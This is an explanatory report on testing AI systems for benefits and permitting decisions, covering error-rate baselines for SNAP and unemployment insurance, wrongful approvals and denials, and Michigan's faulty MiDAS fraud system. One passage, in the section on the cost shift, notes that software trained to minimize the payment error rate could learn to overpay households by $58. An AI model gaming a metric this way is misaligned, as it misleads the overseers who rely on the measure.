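# Using AI to Speed Up Government Permitting and Benefits Decisions, and How to Test It

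## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Government agencies decide claims and applications one at a time. A laid-off worker might apply for unemployment pay, a family for help buying food, a homeowner for permission to add a room, or a utility for permission to run a power line across public land. In each case, an official called an adjudicator has to gather facts, apply the rules and issue a decision that somebody can challenge. American agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026).

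Agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of their permitting and benefits work. One proposal for deciding how far to go is to run the software on old cases and compare its answers with answers that qualified people have checked. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the agency does now, the agency would start using it.

### State capacity, and how it ran out in 2020

The proposal is meant to address weak state capacity. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. For claims and permits, that means doing what laws and policies call for, correctly and on time. Pahlka points out that Congress passed laws on many of the crises of recent years, but that the government had trouble carrying them out.

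Unemployment insurance in 2020 illustrates the problem. The program pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The federal government sets broad rules and pays most of the administrative cost, and each state runs its own program. The U.S. Department of Labor expects states to make 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on whether the state requires an unpaid first week.

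In the week ending March 7, 2020, Americans filed 211,000 new unemployment claims. Two weeks later they filed 3.3 million, and in each of the next two weeks 6.6 million, according to The Century Foundation's *States still challenged in making timely unemployment payments to laid off workers*. The previous record, from 1982, was 695,000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compared March to May 2020 with the same months of 2019 in six states. Ordinary claims rose by between 10 and almost 25 times, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022). When claims under a new federal program for the self-employed and gig workers are included, the largest increase was about 33 times, in Michigan, where claims went from 73,151 to almost 2.5 million.

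Payments fell behind immediately. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a second report with the same date and main title, gives the national share of first payments made within 21 days as about 97% in March 2020 and about 52% in June. Magesh and colleagues give a starting figure of 90%, as do Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation as Due Process*, who average across states. The starting point depends on the measure, but the low point is about half in all three sources. The delays also outlasted the emergency. GAO found that about 18% of people who got a first payment in February 2022 had waited more than ten weeks, compared with less than 1% in March 2020.

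States couldn't simply hire more staff, partly because federal money for running the program follows the number of claims, which had been low for years. Between 2010 and 2019, that funding fell by about 32% after inflation. Minnesota officials told GAO that the federal funding formula implied a staff of about 4,000, which they thought impractical; Ho and colleagues put the state's actual staff at 1,500. New hires also need training, which officially takes six to eight weeks but in practice takes much longer. One claims processor in California still called himself "the new guy" after seventeen years. When California added staff, experienced workers had to stop and teach them, and some tasks took two to five times longer.

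Claimants often could not get anyone to answer the phone. Georgia's labor department received more than nine million calls in April and May 2020, and a state report, *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response*, found that only 4% of calls were answered.

Accuracy fell along with speed. Ho and colleagues report that the share of decisions passing a federal quality audit dropped from over 80% to below 60%, and GAO later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion went to fraud. The food-aid program also had trouble, even though its surge was much smaller, with rolls growing only about 10% in the first pandemic year. In February 2024, the Department of Agriculture was still sending warning letters to 32 states about late benefits.

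### One claim and one permit

For example, a warehouse worker might quit because the night shift is dangerously short of staff, then file for unemployment benefits and explain why she left. The state agency checks her past earnings against employers' quarterly wage reports, which is mostly arithmetic. It also notifies her employer, who may reply that she walked out for no reason. An adjudicator then has to find out what happened, because state law lets only some people who quit collect benefits.

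The weeks of delay happen during this stage, called fact-finding. The adjudicator writes questions to both sides, waits for answers, reads them and often writes again. Magesh and colleagues sat with adjudicators in Colorado and found that many kept private "question banks" in spreadsheets. These adjudicators copied a question from the spreadsheet, pasted it into the case system and edited it to fit the claim. The Century Foundation describes a state where processing one claim required keeping five computer windows open. A fraud flag stops the claim again until the agency confirms the claimant's identity.

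An unemployment claim after an undisputed layoff takes two or three weeks from filing to first check. A disputed claim takes longer, and whoever loses, worker or employer, can appeal to an administrative law judge. Appeals have their own queue, and the share taking six months or more has been growing. Much of this time is spent waiting. Using software to decide claims faster would not make employers respond any sooner, but software that asked the right questions in the first round might save an exchange of letters.

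A building permit goes through a similar process but involves more people. The homeowner submits drawings, and a clerk checks that the set is complete and sends it back if it isn't. Reviewers for zoning, structure and fire safety then compare the drawings with their own parts of the code. They usually find a problem, so the city sends a list of corrections, the architect revises the drawings, and they go back into the queue for review. Inspections follow approval, and an applicant who is denied a permit can generally appeal to a local board and then to a court. The delays come from waiting between steps and from repeated rounds of correction, some of which a better first submission would have avoided.

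Large projects that need a federal permit also need an environmental review, because the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Routine projects can fall into an exempt category, those with uncertain effects get a shorter assessment, and those with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. Specialists and consultants write these documents, other agencies comment, and opponents can sue, arguing that the study was inadequate. If they win, the agency may have to redo part of it. Software is much harder to score on environmental reviews than on benefits decisions, because a benefits case usually ends in a yes or a no, while an environmental review ends in a long document that a court may find inadequate.

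### Three kinds of software

"AI" covers programs that work in very different ways, and they fail differently too.

The oldest kind uses coded rules. A programmer translates the law into instructions, such as one that disqualifies claimants who earn less than a set amount. The same facts always produce the same result, and when the result is wrong, someone can find the faulty line. But law is hard to code when there is a lot of it or when it is vague. California's unemployment program has about 3,600 separate eligibility requirements, by a count that Ho and colleagues take from Pahlka, and ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka* mentions 7,119 pages of unemployment regulations in New Jersey. A rule about earnings is also much easier to code than a judgment about whether a staffing shortage was a good enough reason to quit.

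A predictive model is a statistical program that learns from thousands of past cases which features tended to go with which outcome, then uses them to score a new case. It contains no statement of the law. It can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but it can also pick up the prejudices of whoever made the old decisions, a danger that *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) raises.

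Language models, the newest kind, have learned to read and write ordinary language from large amounts of text, so they can work with the claimant's own account, which the other two kinds handle badly. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues built two of them. The first reads a claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on the night shift. The second drafts questions on the topics that the adjudicator picks, and the adjudicator edits them before they are sent. Language models typically fail by giving fluent answers that are wrong. For example, New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers.

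### Four degrees of authority

How much the software may do on its own is separate from how it works. Martin and colleagues list nine uses in unemployment insurance, ordered by their probable influence on the outcome. Four levels of autonomy are enough for testing.

In its most limited role, software helps staff by turning scanned pages into text, translating, summarizing files or checking draft decisions for mistakes. The Postal Service has used text recognition since 1965, and few people would think its use requires a hearing.

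Software with a somewhat larger role sorts cases. It groups similar claims, sets the order in which adjudicators see them, or selects some for investigation. Sorting doesn't deny any claims, but it can still delay payment, and a flagged claimant may wait weeks for money while others get paid.

The next degree is automatic approval, where the software grants clear cases and leaves the rest to people. The last is automatic denial. There are good reasons to separate the two, though Martin and colleagues group them as "auto-adjudication". When a state finds a problem with an unemployment claim, federal law entitles the claimant to notice and a chance to supply information before a denial. Also, a mistaken approval spends public money, while a mistaken denial harms one household, and 63% of American workers lack the savings to cover a $500 emergency, according to The Century Foundation.

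In one common arrangement, which is hard to place on this scale, the software proposes a decision and an adjudicator signs it. This is formally assistance, but if the adjudicator signs every proposal, the decisions are in effect automated. That risk is real because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

### The proposal as a chain of claims

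An agency that does not test a system has to take it on trust. Ho and colleagues cite a state agency that claimed its system had "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. The proposal offers something better, and it rests on four claims:

1. Agencies hold large archives of decided cases.
2. A system can run on those cases as though they were new.
3. Reviewers can count its errors against checked answers.
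4. If it errs less than the present process, the agency should use it.

The first claim is well supported in at least one place, Colorado. For claims filed since January 2022 alone, the state's archive holds more than 3.3 million disputed or doubtful job separations and 486 million pieces of fact-finding, mostly questions and their answers.

The second and third claims describe a backtest, which means running a system on past cases with only the information available at the time and comparing its answers with the right ones. The limit on information is essential because states have to pay unemployment benefits promptly on what they know, and GAO notes that some payments turn out to be improper only when new facts arrive. An adjudicator who approved such a claim may have done everything correctly. Software given the later facts would look much better than the adjudicator, but the comparison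 would be worthless because the adjudicator didn't have those facts.

The correct answers used in such a test are called the ground truth. The proposal calls for human-vetted ground truth, meaning that qualified people have checked the answers. An archived decision does not meet that standard by itself, since the adjudicator may have been wrong.

The fourth claim needs a baseline because "errs less" is a comparison. That baseline is the measured speed, cost, accuracy and consistency of the existing process. The claim also relates to a legal test for how much procedure the government owes a person. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court made the "risk of an erroneous deprivation" part of that test. Ho and colleagues want agencies to ask whether a human or a machine poses the greater risk of such an error.

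But a deprivation is only one kind of mistake. A wrongful denial rejects an application that meets the rules, and a wrongful approval grants one that doesn't. Adding the two together can mislead. Suppose an office handling 1,000 claims wrongly denies 30 and wrongly approves 30, for 60 errors. With new software, it wrongly denies 45 and wrongly approves 5, for 50 errors. The total falls, but the office now turns away 50 percent more people who qualify.

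Statistical terms make this easier to miss. A false positive is a case that the system wrongly marks "positive", and what "positive" means depends on the question.

| Question | "Positive" means | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this applicant qualify? | Qualifies | Wrongful approval | Wrongful denial |
| Is this claim fraudulent? | Fraud | False accusation | Missed fraud |

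A vendor who promises few false positives is therefore promising to protect the treasury in the first row and the honest claimant in the second. False positives from a fraud-detection system that Michigan deployed in 2013 led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. False negatives also harm people, such as a hungry family that qualifies for food aid but is turned away.

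### Who wants what

Reformers such as Pahlka blame accumulated procedure for much of the trouble. Her example is a federal computer-security law that offers some 300 safeguards to choose from. Each layer of officials finds it safer to demand all of them, so teams spend months on safeguards irrelevant to their project and have less time for testing. She expects rules about AI to become rigid in the same way. She told ChinaTalk that AI can help governments cut through old regulations but cannot replace the political will to reform them.

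A second camp would rather replace staff quickly. Ho and colleagues place the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, in this camp. It combined mass layoffs with AI that nobody had tested for the work.

The third camp is thinking of Michigan and worries most about automated denials. It proposes procedural remedies: notice that a machine is involved, a right to contest the result, and sometimes a right to opt out. The Biden administration's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights took this approach. Martin and colleagues object that if many people opted out of even trivial uses, such as a check for blank answers on a form, agencies would have to run two systems side by side and everyone would wait longer. They would apply more scrutiny to software that acts more autonomously, and have staff regularly check a random sample of its output.

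## How fast and how accurate are agencies without AI?

Two large benefit programs, food aid and unemployment insurance, already run the kind of random checks on human decisions that Martin and colleagues want for software. Reviewers sample decided cases and work each one again from the facts. The results are a fairly good measure of how often agencies pay the wrong amount, but a poorer measure of how often they turn away people who qualify. For permits, agencies publish some data on how long decisions take, but no comparable error rate.

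### How reviewers measure errors in food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in fiscal 2025, according to *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026). States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, and the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Because the states spend federal money, the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) makes them check their own work through quality control reviews.

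The regulation behind these reviews, *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), requires each state to draw separate samples of households receiving benefits and households that the state denied, suspended or cut off.

For a household receiving benefits, the reviewer interviews the family, checks its circumstances against outside sources and works out what it should have received in the sample month. States review about 50,000 cases a year and USDA repeats about half of them, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. If the federal reviewers disagree with the state reviewers, USDA adjusts the state's figure statistically.

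The payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, as a share of all dollars paid. If a family should have received $300 but got $400 or $200, the error is $100. Reviewers ignore small errors for eligible households. The cutoff was $56 a month in fiscal 2024 and is now $58, so a $50 overpayment isn't counted, but a $60 overpayment counts in full. If the household did not qualify at all, the whole payment is an error.

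USDA (2025) announced a national SNAP payment error rate of 10.93% for fiscal 2024, which a state-by-state table from USDA (2025) divides into 9.26% overpaid and 1.67% underpaid. The rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, which USDA (2026) called a modest decrease. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that overpayments were 9.28% of benefits in 2025 and underpayments were 1.33%, so the decrease came entirely from lower underpayments.

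The result of a software test depends heavily on which year's error rate is used as the baseline. The rate was 7.36% in fiscal 2019, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2023*. USDA published no rate for the next two years because of the pandemic, and the 2022 rate was 11.54%. A system with an 8% error rate would be more accurate than the 2025 baseline but less accurate than the 2019 one. The choice of state matters even more, since the 2025 rates ranged from 2.47% in South Dakota to 23.15% in Alaska.

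The payment error rate is not a fraud rate, though people often mistake it for one. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that most overpayments go to households that qualify for some benefit but receive the wrong amount, and that state agencies were responsible for more than half of the dollars overpaid in fiscal 2023.

The SNAP payment error rate also doesn't quite measure how well caseworkers decide. As with unemployment claims, facts that surface later can turn a sound decision into an error. SNAP reviewers may examine a case months afterward, with more time and with documents the caseworker never had, as APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) points out. (APHSA is the association of state human services agencies, so it has an interest in making this point, but the point is sound.) Software that made the same decisions from the same incomplete file would get the same score.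 Better decision-making can't prevent errors caused by a family forgetting to report a new job, but an agency might prevent them by asking at the right time.

Small samples also make the error rates noisy. Each state reviews roughly 1,000 of these cases a year, and state officials have questioned whether so few can represent a whole caseload, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. As a rough guide, if 10% of 1,000 sampled cases had errors, the margin of error would be nearly two percentage points either way. The margin for SNAP will differ, because the payment error rate counts dollars and a few large mistakes can move it. Still, a state whose rate fell by one point after it introduced new software would have little reason to credit the software.

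### Wrongful denials fall under a different rate

When the state wrongly turns a family away, it makes no payment, so the mistake does not count toward the payment error rate. The case and procedural error rate covers these mistakes and is based on the sample of denied, suspended and terminated cases.

In fiscal 2023, reviewers found at least one fault in 44.5% of those cases, but only 17% of the decisions were inaccurate, according to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Another 81% were accurate, and USDA listed the other 2% as "insufficient". The remaining faults were in how the state handled the case. For example, the state sent no notice in 7% of cases, sent one with inaccurate information in 18%, and acted late in 13%. In roughly three out of five faulty cases, reviewers objected to the handling but did not find that the decision was wrong.

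The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, overlooks this difference when it treats the whole 2024 rate of 43.81% as wrongful denials (FRAC 2026). It concludes that in 14 states more than half of eligible applicants and participants were wrongly denied or cut off. USDA's breakdown doesn't support that. The rate is also a share of negative decisions, not of eligible people, most of whom may never receive a negative decision.

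But 17% could understate how often people are wrongly kept out. FRAC explains that if an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state records the denial as proper, for "failure to complete interview", so the statistics miss the agency's mistake. Faulty handling can also harm applicants, because someone who never gets a notice may not know there is a decision to appeal.

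A state can do well on one of the two rates and badly on the other. The table below shows payment error rates for fiscal 2024, from Bergh and Rosenbaum's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* (2026), and case and procedural error rates for the same year, from USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

| | Payment error rate | Case and procedural error rate |
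|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 3.28% | 7.07% |
| Utah | 5.74% | 67.15% |
| Massachusetts | 14.10% | 21.08% |
| Georgia | 15.65% | 82.30% |
| United States | 10.93% | 43.81% |

Utah was among the most accurate states at paying benefits but among the least accurate at denying them. The opposite was true of Massachusetts. If Utah tested software only against its payment error rate, it would be measuring the work it already does well. The payment and denial error rates can't be meaningfully added, because the first is a share of dollars and the second is a share of cases.

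### States will soon pay for one type of error

Until recently, a state with a high payment error rate only had to submit a plan for improvement and sometimes owed a penalty, half of which it could spend on fixing the problem. Under H.R. 1, the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025, most states will pay part of the cost of benefits starting in October 2027, and the payment error rate will determine how much.

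A state with a payment error rate below 6% will pay nothing. From 6% up to 8% it will pay 5% of benefits, from 8% up to 10% it will pay 10%, and at 10% or above it will pay 15%. For the first year, states can use their rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026. California's 2025 rate was 10.93%, and 15% of its benefits is about $1.9 billion a year. Getting the rate just below 10% would save it around $600 million, but sampling error alone could change the measured rate by that much. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that sampling error will make states' shares swing considerably from year to year.

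As an exception, states with error rates of 13.33% or more get a delay of a year or two, a provision that reportedly won over Alaska's senators. New Jersey had a rate of 14.33% in 2024 and then cut it to 6.86%, the largest improvement in the country. As a result, the state may owe about $100 million that it would not have owed yet if its rate had stayed the same.

States pay no comparable charge for wrongful denials. FRAC notes that Congress used to pay bonuses to states that performed well, including those with low case and procedural error rates, but ended them in 2018. Bergh and Rosenbaum of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants the cost sharing repealed, argue that states now have a reason to keep eligible people out.

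Corinth, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, shows that the incentive is more selective than that. Enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate whenever the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. In a state with a 10% error rate, a retiree with a fixed pension might be due $200 a month with an expected error of $4, or 2%, so enrolling her lowers the rate. A house cleaner whose earnings change every week might be due $400 with an expected error of $80, or 20%, so enrolling him raises it. Although both qualify, the state gains from finding more people like the retiree and from asking the house cleaner for more proof, or from his dropping out of the process.

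Corinth also found that this rate rewards small overpayments. USDA divides errors by total benefits, which include overpayments, and it does not count an eligible household's overpayment of $58 or less as an error. A state would therefore get its best score by overpaying every eligible household by $58. States may not do this on purpose, but software trained to minimize the rate could end up doing so without anyone intending it.

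Some states have asked for more paperwork. Arizona laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then tightened its document requirements. It told some applicants to get a signed statement that nobody else lived in their home, a rule it has since reversed. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that the number of people receiving SNAP in Arizona fell by more than half in ten months. Legislators in 35 states introduced roughly 100 bills in response to the federal law in 2026, according to CBPP's *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026). Bills in nine of those states would require every citizen who applies to document their citizenship.

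Cost sharing less clearly explains the 9.9% national fall in enrolled households between June 2025 and April 2026. If it did, states with the most to gain from a lower error rate should have lost the largest share of households. Corinth tested this by grouping states by their 2024 error rates. Caseloads fell by 10.3% in the states with the strongest incentive, or 9.0% without Arizona, compared with 7.0% in low-error states and 7.2% in states with error rates high enough to qualify for the delay. These differences were not statistically significant. However, the comparison can't detect an effect that was equal across all states, and the same law expanded work requirements and removed some refugees from the program, which could also have lowered enrollment. The incentive is real and Arizona is a serious warning, but the size of the national effect is unknown.

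Congress is still debating the timing. CBPP wants a two-year delay for every state, while *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Boccia and Turman, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes using the farm bill to let high-error states keep passing the cost of their mistakes to federal taxpayers. Either way, states are now looking for ways to lower their payment error rates. A vendor could do that with software that calculates benefits more accurately or with software that more readily asks applicants for another pay stub.

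### Unemployment insurance samples its denials too

The Labor Department's program for checking unemployment claims, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, comes closer to what a test of AI needs. Every week, state investigators draw a random sample of paid claims, contact the claimant and employers again, and decide whether the payment was right. They also sample three types of denial: those for earning too little beforehand, for how the job ended, and for not meeting a continuing condition such as being available for work.

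Dividing denials this way is useful because software will probably do much better on past earnings than on disputes about why a job ended, and a single error rate would hide the difference. The investigators also check directly whether the claimant should have been paid, so a badly worded letter is not counted as a wrong decision.

The samples of denials are small, though, at about 150 of each type per state per year. If 10% of them were wrong, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. A state could narrow the margin by pooling several years, but the result would average over changes in law and staff. The program also doesn't count people who gave up before the agency reached a decision. In 2020, they must have included many of those whose calls went unanswered.

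In the separate federal quality audit that Ho and colleagues cite, reviewers grade how well the adjudicator gathered the facts, applied the law and explained the result. A decision can fail that audit and still have the right outcome, so the audit can't show how often outcomes are wrong.

### Permitting agencies count years, and only for a few reviews

The best figures on environmental reviews come from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the reviews. It puts the median time for an environmental impact statement at 2.8 years for 2019 to 2024, and at 2.2 years for 2024 alone.

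The measured period runs from the agency's published notice that it intends to prepare a statement to the final statement. A developer may have spent a year or more before the notice on field surveys and talks with the agency. The formal decision, any remaining permits and perhaps a lawsuit come after the final statement. Since 2023, federal law has generally given agencies two years to finish a statement, which gives them a reason to do more of the work before publishing the notice. If they do, the median will fall even though developers wait just as long. Software that drafts chapters faster could shorten the measured period but might have little effect on how long the whole project takes.

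These durations also cover only a tiny part of the work. In *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), GAO found that the government did not know how many reviews it conducted, because most agencies did not routinely count the shorter assessments or the uses of exempt categories. The Council estimated that impact statements made up less than 1% of all reviews and exemptions about 95%. An agency that used AI to sort routine projects into exempt categories would be automating the most common decision without a national count of those decisions or their error rate.

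Cities often have better records, because a building permit has an application date and an issue date. California requires cities to report these dates for new housing, and the state's housing department used them in a 2023 review of San Francisco. Planning approval took an average of 523 days, and the building permit took another 605, the longest in the state. The 605 days run from submission to permit, so they include the weeks when the architect had the plans back for corrections. To predict how much time faster plan checking would save, the city would need to separate its own days from the applicant's. It would also need to know how many of the corrections were necessary, which it can't learn from the elapsed time.

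### What a usable baseline has to record

An agency that wants to test software against its present process should first measure how long each case takes and how much of that time each party held it. It should record the full distribution as well as the median, because some claimants may wait ten weeks even when the median is three. It should also count the cases that applicants abandoned, because otherwise an office could appear faster by wearing people down until they gave up.

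Agencies seldom have data on staff time, which is different from how long an applicant waits. If a claim sits for a month but takes forty minutes of work, software that halves the work saves twenty minutes of staff time and barely shortens the wait. GAO found that most agencies did not track what their environmental reviews cost. The main exception, the Department of Energy, tracked its payments to contractors, which had a median of $1.4 million per environmental impact statement.

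Agencies need to record errors in random samples of both approvals and denials, and count mistakes about eligibility separately from defective notices. The samples also have to be large enough to support the decision being made. To detect an improvement of one percentage point, an agency will need several thousand cases, many more than a state reviews for SNAP in a year.

None of the published figures measures how much the result depends on which official decides the case. Error rates in South Dakota and Alaska may differ because of their caseworkers, their rules or their applicants, and the rates alone can't be used to tell which. An agency can measure this directly by giving the same files to several adjudicators who don't see each other's answers. If they disagree on one file in five, then software that disagrees with a given adjudicator on one file in five may be no worse than another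 adjudicator.

Finally, the baseline should include the burden on applicants, such as hours on hold, trips to an office, architect's fees for another round of drawings, and weeks without money. An agency that measures only its own staff time would count a shorter interview as an improvement even if applicants had to submit more documents. SNAP offices could start by counting churn, their term for when a household loses its benefits and enrolls again within a few months. These households usually qualified the whole time and went without food aid because of paperwork.

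## How are wrongful approvals and wrongful denials counted?

When reviewers re-examine a decision, they check whether the applicant qualified and classify the decision as a correct approval, a wrongful approval, a correct denial or a wrongful denial. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 applications and 7,000 of the applicants qualify. It wrongly denies 700 of those 7,000 and wrongly approves 300 of the other 3,000.

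| | Approved | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies | 6,300 | 700 (wrongful denials) | 7,000 |
| Does not qualify | 300 (wrongful approvals) | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The agency decided 9,000 of the 10,000 cases correctly, so its overall accuracy is 90%. The rows of the table give its two error rates. It denied 700 of the 7,000 people who qualify and approved 300 of the 3,000 who don't, so both rates are 10%. The columns show that these same mistakes make up 20.6% of the 3,400 denials and 4.5% of the 6,600 approvals.

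The column figures depend on the share of applicants who qualify as well as on how well the agency decides. If only 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants qualified and the agency kept both error rates at 10%, then 4.5% of denials and 20.6% of approvals would be wrong. A vendor's claim that "95% of our approvals are correct" may therefore not hold in a state where a different share of applicants qualifies.

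A qualified person deciding whether to apply faces a 10% chance of being wrongly denied. For someone who has already been denied, the chance that the agency made a mistake is 20.6% if nothing else is known about the case.

An auditor usually starts from the columns, because nobody knows who qualifies until someone has reviewed the files. To work back to the rows, she has to sample denials as well as approvals. If she finds that 20.6% of denials are wrong and 95.5% of approvals are right, she can estimate about 700 wrongful denials and 6,300 correct approvals. That means about 7,000 people qualify, and the agency turned away 10% of them.

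If the average benefit is $300 a month, the 300 wrongful approvals cost a budget office $90,000 a month. The 700 wrongful denials reduce its spending by $210,000 a month, and the accounts don't record that saving as a mistake. The payment error rate in food aid also leaves out wrongful denials. *Is This Working?*, by Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues, advises states trying to lower that rate to concentrate on errors above the $58 cutoff. It also warns that the effort may increase denials, and recommends that states track how many people lose benefits over missed interviews and missing documents.

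### When fraud is rare, most flags are false

The gap between rows and columns becomes much larger when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose it screens 100,000 claims for fraud, and 1% are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
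| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

About 85% of the 5,850 flags are false. The software classifies about 95% of claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, only a third of the same software's flags would be false. With fraud at 1%, the agency would have to cut the share of honest claimants flagged from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct.

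Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agency does after a flag. If an investigator phones each flagged person, finding one real fraud for every six or seven calls may be a good use of her time. If the agency instead stops payments or starts collecting penalties, it harms 4,950 honest people.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In Michigan, a flag could lead to a penalty without anyone reading the file. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on October 1, 2013. The agency was under financial pressure after the recession. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state auditor found it had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. A consultant recommended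 automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too harsh on claimants and were reluctant to make them.

That detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), which also describes how the system worked. Michigan law defines fraud as an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional falsehood or omission. MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing benefit claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS divided them equally over the quarter's 13 weeks. For example, if a roofer earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost his job and collected benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would credit him with $500 in wages every week, and he would seem to have worked the whole time he was collecting benefits.

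MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether he had intentionally given false information, and why he believed he was entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. Choosing "I needed the money" produced a finding of fraud even if he had answered no to the first question. Failing to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail also produced a finding of fraud. MiDAS could examine claims up to six years old, so questionnaires went to people who had stopped collecting benefits long before, and the agency did not check whether their addresses were current. Email notices told claimants to look at their online accounts but did not mention fraud.

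For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest. The agency collected by taking tax refunds and garnishing wages. One claimant, Grant Bauserman, got a bill for $19,910 and protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later it decided he had been eligible and returned the money (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

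MiDAS also lacked some of the evidence. It could not read faxed forms that staff had scanned into a separate filing system, and some records were lost in the move from the old mainframe. Judges hearing appeals had noticed the problem by April 2014, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation. The agency kept letting the computer decide fraud cases until August 2015.

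MiDAS had no way to determine intent, which the law required for every finding, so the rarity of fraud does not explain all of this.

### What the 93% error rate measures

In 2016 the agency re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud findings it then counted, and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it re-examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% is the share of findings reviewed by then in which the agency found no fraud. It doesn't mean that MiDAS mishandled 93% of claims or accused 93% of honest claimants. Calculating the share of honest claimants accused would require the number of honest claims that MiDAS screened and did not flag, which the review did not cover.

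The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency did not choose those cases at random either. It began with the ones the computer had decided, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate fell as the review went on. The table shows the final results for people who had not appealed, from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last column is calculated from the percentages the agency published.

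| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Cases reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% error rate to all of the 60,000-plus findings, which would make about 56,000 of them wrong. The completed review supports a figure of about 44,000 wrong findings.

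The state auditor reported in 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings appealed to them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). This does not by itself confirm the 93% figure, because it covers only appealed findings, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Judges also upheld only 21% of the agency's appealed decisions that did not involve fraud.

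A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't due but had not intended to cheat. This doesn't fit well with the agency's own earlier breakdown, which covered only cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals the problem was averaged wages, so the agency often could not show any overpayment. Reviewers also overturned every finding based on a claimant's failure to reply, though some of those claimants may have committed fraud that nobody could prove. The reversals are a fair count of findings the agency had no grounds to make, which is the right test for a penalty, but a poor estimate of how many claimants were honest.

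### How many people did Michigan falsely accuse?

Published counts range from 20,000 to more than 60,000, mainly because some count people and others count cases. The lowest count comes from the first batch of reviews. Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives more than 34,000 individuals, which matches the number of reversed cases that the computer had decided alone. The federal court's figure of 67,740 "individuals" probably counts cases too, because it is almost exactly the sum of the 62,784 cases in the table and another 4,955 that went through appeals.

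The most common figure is 40,000, which Ho and colleagues, Carr and Kohl all use. It probably comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), which reported that about 40,000 residents had cases under review. The agency had not finished that review, and it later upheld some of the fraud findings.

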